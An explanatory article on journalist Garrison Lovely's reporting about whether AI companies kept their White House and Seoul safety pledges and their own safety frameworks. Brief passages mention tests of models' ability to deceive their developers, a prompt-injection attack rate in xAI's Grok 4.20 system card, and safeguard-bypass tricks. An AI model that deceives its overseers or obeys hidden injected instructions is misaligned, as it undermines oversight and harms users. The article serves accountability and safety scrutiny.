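# Garrison Lovely's scrutiny of whether AI labs keep their safety commitments

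## Lovely's reporting and the pledges he measures companies against

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who writes about the economics and politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his work compares what AI companies have promised on safety with what they later do. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which companies make publicly but no law obliges them to keep. They mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Seven companies made a set of pledges to the White House in July 2023, and sixteen signed another set at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several have also published their own detailed safety policies, and Lovely holds them to these as well.

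### Career and interests

Lovely began writing about AI without technical training. In Current Affairs' interview *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, he said he had held off for that reason, but changed his mind after reading coverage that he thought either rehashed company press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand. He was previously known for writing about subjects such as psychedelics, prisons and management consulting. OR Books' *Garrison Lovely* lists both "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower", his cover story for The Nation, and his cover story on AI for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He has since written about AI for The New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg, TIME and others.

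Lovely's reporting on safety commitments appears mostly in Obsolete, a newsletter he describes as being about the political economy of AI. All of it reflects his interest in capitalism. He told Current Affairs that powerful AI systems are profitable to build, while safety takes money and time, and that a company that takes the risks does not bear all of the harm if things go wrong.

He published a book, also called *Obsolete*, at the end of September 2026. According to Obsolete, it draws on hundreds of conversations with researchers, advocates and industry insiders. It argues that the public should force the companies to stop trying to replace human labour. Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), observed that Lovely takes a bird's-eye view, while other recent books on AI and work follow workers on the ground.

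In January 2025 Lovely began six months as a Reporter in Residence at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose programme offered a monthly stipend and left journalists full editorial control. Omidyar Network is also an investor in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It joined the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation in buying just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If anything, the connection gave Lovely a reason to go easy on Anthropic. He disclosed both the funding and the investment in a May 2025 article that criticised the company.

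Lovely currently funds part of his newsletter's work with a grant from JueYan Zhang, made through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. He discloses the grant in the newsletter and states that he has complete editorial independence. He has also described himself as one of the more public left-wing effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. These ties may well influence which stories he picks, but they matter less to his comparisons of companies' conduct with their pledges, since readers can check most of those against public documents.

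### How he works

Obsolete's May 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* is a good example of Lovely's method. He compared a sentence from the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy with the version in force when the company released Claude Opus 4. He asked Anthropic about the difference and published its answer, including a spokesperson's objection to the suggestion that the company could rewrite the policy at any time. Anthropic wrote again after publication, and Lovely added its further response and a notice at the top of the article. The notice clarified that a marked-up PDF on the company's website did discuss the change, although the main version history did not flag it.

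Lovely made the finding in that article himself, but much of the surrounding material came from other newsrooms. He cited a Financial Times report on shorter safety testing at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and TIME's reporting on Anthropic's board. Because one article may combine an original discovery with half a dozen facts reported elsewhere, readers who want to know what Lovely has uncovered have to check the source of each claim.

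He also quotes current and former staff, often anonymously. The May 2025 article cites a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company. A former OpenAI employee wrote to him that, even from inside, it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it. Such accounts help explain how promises lapse, but outsiders cannot verify them, so they deserve less weight than the removal of a sentence from a public document.

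Whether a company has kept its safety commitments depends on what it promised, and the official texts are narrower and vaguer than news coverage tends to suggest.

### The White House commitments

President Joe Biden's administration announced the White House commitments on 21 July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI does not appear in any of the three rounds of signatories listed in *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online overview of company conduct.

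The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, and two of them matter most for Lovely's subject. One concerns testing. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking or misusing a model to find out what harm it can do, for all major public releases of new models within scope. They were to give significant attention to:

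- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems
- its capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

They also promised to draw on independent experts for this work, although they did not undertake to name them.

The other commitment is to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report covers the companies' safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. No clause sets a deadline. The preamble comes closest by describing a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, and it counts publishing the results of risk assessments as part of that duty. This suggests, but doesn't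 quite require, a report at or before launch.

The scope clause is the weakest point in any claim that a company broke the commitments. Where commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, practically every flagship model since then is covered. If the frontier moves with the market, a company could release a model that only equals its rivals' best and owe no report on it. The examples suggest a fixed date, since they are all models from that period, but the text doesn't specify one.

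The remaining commitments cover sharing information, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, labelling AI-generated images and sound, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change. The companies intended all eight to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the pledges did not specify who would check on the companies. The White House called the pledges only a first step towards binding obligations.

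### The Seoul commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories, named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), included xAI, the French developer Mistral AI, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other organisations had joined by February 2025. Of the five developers most often involved in disputes over broken promises, only xAI signed just one of the two sets, the Seoul commitments.

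| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, July 2023 | Yes, May 2024 |
| OpenAI | Yes, July 2023 | Yes, May 2024 |
| Meta | Yes, July 2023 | Yes, May 2024 |
| Anthropic | Yes, July 2023 | Yes, May 2024 |
| xAI | No | Yes, May 2024 |

The Seoul text covers more models than the White House one. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model does not have to beat its rivals to count. The companies still decide which of their products meet the definition. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

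The document centres on risk thresholds. Each company agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose that point, and give specific examples. It must then assess whether a model has crossed the threshold and how close it is to doing so, and set out in advance what it will do if a model crosses it. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This goes well beyond the White House pledges, which include no promise to hold a model back. However, the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments only "as appropriate".

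The companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations, such as those by independent testers or their home governments, but the text does not oblige them to commission any.

Three passages deal with disclosure. The companies affirmed a list of current best practices, which includes reporting publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The wording is close to that of the White House text. In paragraph VII they also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In paragraph VIII they agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in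 assessing the risks of their models. This wording allows a company to involve no outsiders, provided it says so. It is less clear whether the company must give this explanation for every model or may give it once, in a general policy.

The terms "system card" and "safety report" do not appear in the Seoul text, so a critic who says that a missing safety report violates it has to rely on the best-practice list and the transparency paragraph. That reading is reasonable, but it gives a company more room to argue than the explicit reporting duty in the White House commitments does.

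### Safety reports and safety frameworks

A safety report, also called a system card or model card, is a company's account of a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a typical example, covers a model that carries out multi-step research on the internet. It explains what the model can do, what it was built from, and what safety testing OpenAI did before launch.

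A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, outsiders would look in the model's safety report to learn whether the company ran the relevant test on its newest model and what the result was. Without the report, they cannot tell whether the company is following the framework.

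Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December. The Seoul commitments extended this practice to all signatories, who agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Seoul deadline probably accounts for part of that growth, but legislation has also encouraged companies to publish frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies in the table had published and updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth",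 because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

It is easy to verify that a company has published a safety framework, but harder to verify that it follows one. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post written in response to the Seoul announcement, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies kept to them. Lovely's reporting addresses that lack of attention by examining whether companies keep their commitments.

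### Three ways to fall short

A company can fail to keep a safety promise in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

A company may fail to act on a pledge. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team called Superalignment, which was to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company disbanded the team about a year later, and Lovely told Current Affairs that, according to another outlet's report, the team had never received the promised share. When a company has published nothing at all, the omission is easy to see, and the dispute is then over whether the promise covered the case.

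A company may also publish a safety report late or with too little detail. This is harder to judge, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline or minimum length for safety reports. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) tied the omission to both sets of pledges. Once Google had published a report, the complaint shifted to delay and missing detail. The campaign group PauseAI, in its *Open Letter Background Information*, therefore accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the Seoul paragraph on risk assessment, but alleged an explicit breach of the paragraph on outside involvement. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied, in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including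 those made in Seoul.

Finally, a company may change the promise. It can then comply with its current policy while doing something an earlier version ruled out, which is what Lovely alleged about Anthropic's RSP. He accepts that companies should revise their frameworks as they learn more, but he wants a clear distinction between clarifying details and reneging on an earlier commitment. The Seoul text only partly supports him. It lets signatories change their approaches if they announce the changes publicly and give reasons. A silent revision would break that condition, but a company might be able to weaken its policy openly as long as it still had thresholds and a commitment to stop if it could not keep a model's risks below them.

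## Models released without the promised safety reports

In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta all faced complaints that they had released a model with no safety report, a late one or a very thin one. A pledge to publish safety reports applies only to frontier models that the company has released, and what it publishes must count as a report. OpenAI and Google responded by disputing what "frontier model," "released" and "report" covered.

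In an April 2025 article for Obsolete, mainly about a change in OpenAI's safety leadership, Lovely mentioned that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 the day before without a safety report. He relayed the company's explanation from TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), in which spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get its own system card.

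### OpenAI and the word "frontier"

Lovely objected that OpenAI used the word "frontier" inconsistently. OpenAI had released Deep Research in February 2025 and, according to TIME, published the safety report 22 days later. In that report, OpenAI called Deep Research a frontier model. TechCrunch had also mentioned the delay, but the point about the label appears to be Lovely's own.

OpenAI could not use its GPT-4.1 defence for Deep Research, because OpenAI itself had applied the label. TIME reported that the company said it had done "rigorous safety testing". Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, got some information about the tests by asking for it, but most users had to wait for the report.

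The defence of releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report was better than its critics allowed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025) quoted a fuller version that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a month later. He argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model, in intelligence. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so the public could not yet use o3 for comparison when GPT-4.1 launched.

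However, GPT-4.1 also trailed rivals already on the market. The May 2025 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) collects the companies' own benchmark scores. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%. On a test of fixing real software, GPT-4.1 scored 55% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70%. The Seoul definition covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI had a good case that GPT-4.1 fell outside it. Its case was weaker under the White House commitments, because if their "current industry frontier" means the models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably well past it.

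A model can also be dangerous without being the best available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, pointed out that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, an earlier model, and found some risks that were too low to block its release. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether the improvement had raised those risks enough to block a release. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, similarly told TechCrunch that the gains in performance made a report more important.

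OpenAI partly addressed these complaints on 14 May 2025, when it launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish the results of its internal safety tests more often. The same day, it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, having previously offered the model only to developers.

Lovely overstated what OpenAI committed to at Seoul. He wrote that companies commonly test frontier models before release and publish the results alongside the launch, and that OpenAI had committed to this practice at Seoul. The Seoul text covers testing and public reporting, but it does not require the report to come out at launch.

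### Shorter testing at OpenAI

The same article cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. People involved also complained that the work was less thorough and lacked resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

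Lovely did original reporting by asking OpenAI about the Financial Times story. A spokesperson told him that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that accounts of reduced testing were not very fair. The spokesperson also referred him to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published that day. The spokesperson did not say how long testers had spent on o3, so the reply did little to rebut the story.

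Even if the report was right, OpenAI did not necessarily break a promise. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text says how long testing must last, and a company can automate some of it. Checking whether a safety report was missing would not have revealed the short testing time either. Testers said they had only days to examine o3, yet OpenAI published a safety report on it within a day of its release.

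### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the "experimental" release

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, clearly a frontier model, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That same week, Transformer accused Google of breaking a promise, before larger outlets took up the charge. It noted that Google's announcement never used the word "safety" and that no system card accompanied the model. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had not answered Transformer's questions by publication.

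On 2 April a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a report because the release was experimental. She said Google was releasing the model in a limited way to gather feedback and would publish a model card when it launched the production version.

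"Limited" was a strange description because, as TIME later pointed out, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users only days before Doshi spoke. The Seoul commitments apply to "deploying" a frontier model and make no exception for experiments. They don't define deployment, so Google's argument is conceivable, but it would allow a company to put off its obligations for as long as it called a model experimental.

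Fortune published its own investigation on 9 April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, cited the White House and Seoul pledges and a code of conduct that the G7 group of wealthy democracies had drawn up in October 2023. Google had agreed to follow the code, which also calls for public reporting on advanced AI systems. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, but the company did not answer.

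Lovely relayed this finding in his article the following week. Fortune's headline had called the missing report an "apparent violation". Lovely dropped the word "apparent", although the body of Fortune's article was nearly as blunt as he was. His description of the facts was correct when he wrote it, but Google published its first model card the next day.

### What Google published, and when

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It has a cover and seven numbered pages, though Fortune described it as six pages long. Much of it covers benchmarks and training hardware. The safety results compare the new model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests, including one of how often it broke Google's content rules. Google named excessive refusals and a "preachy" tone as the model's main safety limitations.

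Google said in the card that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it gave no results and mentioned no outside testers. It promised a separate report on those capabilities soon, and a full technical report once the whole model family was generally available. When Fortune asked about the delay, Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the document "meager". He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to withhold results until the model reached all users. Google had said it would publish a full safety report only once per model family. Bankston worried that this could leave out specialised versions, which may behave quite differently from the model they are based on.

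The card also undermined the claim that the March release was only an experiment. Google presented the card as a report on the newly launched "Preview" version, but ran the benchmarks on the experimental model of 25 March. In a footnote to the May edition, Google explained that the model it had been calling "Preview" would now be called "Experimental (03-25)". The public had therefore been using the model described in the card for three weeks before the card came out.

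On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added the results of its dangerous-capability tests. In the edition of 9 May, these tests cover four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- a model's ability to deceive its developers

Google defines "critical capability levels" for each area. A model that reaches one could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google also sets alert thresholds well below those levels to give itself time to prepare.

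Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, though it did not reach any critical level. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The first model card did not include the alert threshold result, which was probably the most important safety finding about the model.

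Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying "that model". In its April model card, Google wrote that it had carried out a range of evaluations "prior to release", including dangerous-capability tests. The May edition omits "prior to release" and puts the dangerous-capability tests in their own section, which gives no dates for them. This may be routine editing, since the May card also covers a newer version of the model.

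Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google's alert thresholds are meant to let it assume that if one model stays below them, any model it builds before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level. That is a reasonable way to schedule tests, but it is not quite the same as testing the new model before releasing it. The documents don't establish whether Google did that for 2.5 or relied on its tests of 2.0.

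A longer technical report followed in late June, according to Fortune. The campaign group PauseAI complained in its timeline of the affair, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, that none of the documents published by then had named the outside testers or disclosed whether any government was involved.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. PauseAI (2025) rejected the "experimental" defence and argued that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, commit to a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside bodies that tested each model and the dates of the tests.

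Google told TIME, which had the letter first, that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. Google also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Lovely is not known to have written about the letter or this disclosure.

Google did not clearly breach its Seoul commitments by giving the institute late access. The Seoul text does not require companies to seek outside evaluations, and it defines a company's home government by where the company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Google had not promised early access at Seoul, though British lawmakers had good reason to expect it because DeepMind is based in London and the institute had tested earlier Gemini models.

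Google is harder to defend on paragraph VIII, which commits companies to explaining how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google could have done this in a sentence, but it failed to answer direct questions in April, referred in its model card to unnamed "third party external testers", and confirmed the institute's role only in August. It could still argue that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and may not require an explanation for each model. Google denied any breach and told TIME that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute.

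Google was not the worst offender. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby, and that it was also worried about other apparent violations.

### xAI and Meta

Lovely is not known to have reported on the safety documents that xAI or Meta published with their models. The evidence about both companies comes from other outlets and from xAI's own reports.

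xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted, the company had signed only the Seoul commitments. xAI did not reply when Fortune asked whether a report existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". His employer competes with xAI, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing.

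xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, although TIME was still writing on 29 August that xAI had yet to release one. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the version of Grok 4 offered to developers scored 60%, while human experts averaged 22%. xAI wrote that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests because of the model's abilities in those fields. Grok 4's users had spent those six weeks with no public account of the risk.

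Because of the delay, the card's scores may not describe the system that people used in July. xAI reported results for the versions "now available" to customers, with the safeguards in place in August. It had changed the model's standing instructions after release, when Grok 4 was found to be looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. OpenAI had faced a related complaint in December 2024, when, according to TechCrunch, it published a safety report with benchmark results for a different version of a model from the one it had deployed.

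xAI was publishing more by the time of its *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026. In it, the company reported giving unnamed outside evaluators an early version of the model to test. In one test, attackers who hid malicious instructions in material that the model reads succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% in the Grok 4 card. The two tests may have used different safeguards, so the model had not necessarily become that much easier to hijack, but people outside xAI could notice the difference only because the company published both reports.

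Meta published a model card for Llama 4, a model it released in April 2025. Fortune found the card about as short and limited in detail as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers also criticised it. A short card does not in itself break either set of pledges, but one that left out safety evaluations or adversarial testing results would fall short of the White House text, even if Meta published it promptly.

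### Release reporting in late 2026

All four companies have now published safety reports on flagship models, and the remaining complaints are mostly about timing and detail. xAI's timing has changed little. It wrote in its Grok 4.20 report that the model was already publicly available in its apps. The Seoul commitments still allow companies to publish a report after releasing the model.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before companies could deploy them in the United States. Under that rule, Google could not have waited until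 after the launch to hand over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

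## Safety policies changed after publication

A company must be able to revise its safety framework because it writes the rules before the models they cover exist. Anthropic (2023) admitted this in the first version of its framework, the RSP, comparing the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It expected most later changes to be small, such as adding a safety level. A revision looks worse when it frees the company from a commitment that is about to take effect.

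Lovely distinguished clarification from reneging, and also wrote in Obsolete that Anthropic should clearly flag any change significant enough to need approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it to account. This slightly misstates the Trust's role. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP and only consults the Trust. Because the board consults the Trust on every change, the Trust's involvement doesn't show which changes are major. A more useful test is whether the company may now do something the old text ruled out, and whether it said so.

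A company can loosen a rule and still pass that test if it is open about the change, as Anthropic was in October 2024. It disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, under a rule that required one every three months. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the old schedule had led to rushed work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post comparing the two versions of the policy, criticized the new wording as too loose to guarantee tests even every six months.

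### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. In 2023 it classed its models as ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed some ability to act and copy themselves without human help. It left the higher levels undefined, but committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

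In a more specific passage, Anthropic promised to define two things before it first trained an ASL-3 model: the dangerous capabilities that would make a model ASL-4, and the "warning sign evaluations", or tests, that would show a model approaching them. That way, it would always have limits in place for the next generation.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Lovely published his article the same day, pointing out that the current RSP did not define ASL-4. He described the promise as one not to release an ASL-3 model before defining ASL-4. The 2023 deadline was stricter because it applied to training.

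Anthropic's spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards. This is a weaker explanation than it seems, since Anthropic had already written in 2023 that an ASL was primarily a set of safety measures. The spokesperson also stressed that changes follow a set process in which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose them and the board must approve them. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely included this in the article but replied that the company had originally promised the warning-sign tests too.

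The successive versions of the RSP support parts of both accounts.

| RSP version | What Anthropic promised or published about ASL-4 |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to define capabilities and warning-sign tests before training an ASL-3 model |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Promised to add capability thresholds; stopped fixing its tests in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Published capability thresholds; dropped the promise to define tests one level ahead |
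| 2.2, May 2025 | Kept the thresholds; still left most of the safeguards for a later update |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the ASL-4 standards |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still promised to add the thresholds, and the company did so the following March. One threshold covers a model that could make a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists roughly as capable as a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, did not yet explain what safeguards such a model would need.

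Anthropic admitted the change most clearly in the changelog at the end of that document, where it wrote that in March it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define tests one level ahead. It said that capabilities do not fall naturally into levels and that the approach would add "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) dated the change to October 2024, as the spokesperson's answer had implied, but the changelog dates the decision to 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release of Opus 4.

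Lovely's complaint about how Anthropic flagged the change is stronger than his corrections might suggest. Anthropic did record the change in the changelog, as a reader pointed out to him, and in the marked-up PDF. But on its version-history page, Anthropic (2026) still describes the March revision as "minor updates clarifying" its thresholds. The entry mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the promise it replaced.

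A reader on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists where Lovely had reposted the Obsolete article, raised a different objection, that the deadline might not have arrived if Opus 4 had not reached ASL-3. Anthropic had called its use of ASL-3 safeguards "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined that the model had definitively passed the threshold.

However, in 2023 Anthropic had tied the deadline to when a model triggered its ASL-3 tests, which it had designed to trigger below the level of real danger. *Activating ASL3 Protections* also explains that Anthropic must apply the higher standard to any model it has not shown to be far enough below the threshold. The objection makes a literal breach uncertain, because nobody knows whether Opus 4 would have triggered the tests planned in 2023, but it does not address the complaint that Anthropic withdrew the promise.

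Lovely was therefore wrong to suggest that ASL-4 had no public definition at all, but right that Anthropic had broken part of its promise. Because the tests were missing, outsiders had no agreed way to check Anthropic's announcement that it had "ruled out" the need for ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4.

### Protection against insiders

Another commenter on the EA Forum pointed to a change Anthropic had made on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. Lovely replied that it was "a more significant walkback" than the one in his article.

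The change concerned the ASL-3 rules on protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to guard against, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to the Center for AI Safety, the rules no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to "systems that process model weights".

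Anthropic argued that this barely affected the risk. It said a weapons catastrophe would probably involve many people using an unguarded model, and they would be more likely to get one through a widely shared trick for bypassing safeguards than through theft. It also said few employees could steal the weights. This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but Anthropic did not say how many employees could do so, and outside criminals often break in through an insider's account.

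Anthropic listed the revision on its website but called it minor. Lovely's judgement still seems right, because the ASL-4 promise concerned preparations for future models, while this change lowered the protection required for a model that was about to be released. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old standard, but no public evidence shows that.

### The Trust's board seats

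Anthropic had cited the Trust's involvement as a reason to believe it could not change the RSP at will, so Lovely looked at whether the Trust was working as planned. He cited a May 2024 TIME report, based on the company's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024. When he checked the company's website in May 2025, he found only four directors. Anthropic had not answered his question about this by the time he published.

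The number of directors suggests that a seat was still empty six months after the date TIME had reported, but it does not show how many of the directors the Trust had chosen. Lovely wrote that the Trust "appears to have fallen short", which is about the strongest claim the evidence supports. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

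### OpenAI's Preparedness team and framework

Lovely began his April 2025 article on OpenAI by reporting that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of the Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, had left the role weeks earlier without any announcement from the company. Lovely learned of it from Candela's LinkedIn post, which said he was now an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI had also made no announcement when it moved Candela's predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. The Information reported that move. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all".

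OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and divided the Preparedness team's work among several teams. The group's leadership would rotate every year to combine continuity with fresh perspectives.

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments require a company to announce such moves, so staying silent did not violate them. Lovely named five staff members who had joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when the company created it in May 2024, and only two were still in the same or similar roles. OpenAI's framework did not name the members of the new advisory group, which made it harder for outsiders to know who was applying the rules.

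OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework shortly after Lovely asked for comment on Candela's departure. His enquiry is very unlikely to have prompted the revision itself, since the spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had dropped a promise to test models it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests can reveal abilities that a determined misuser might bring out in a model. Adler was "overall happy" with the policy update, but he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", a criticism that Lovely relayed. Adler considered the change much more than a clarification, because OpenAI could now skip a kind of test it had promised to run.

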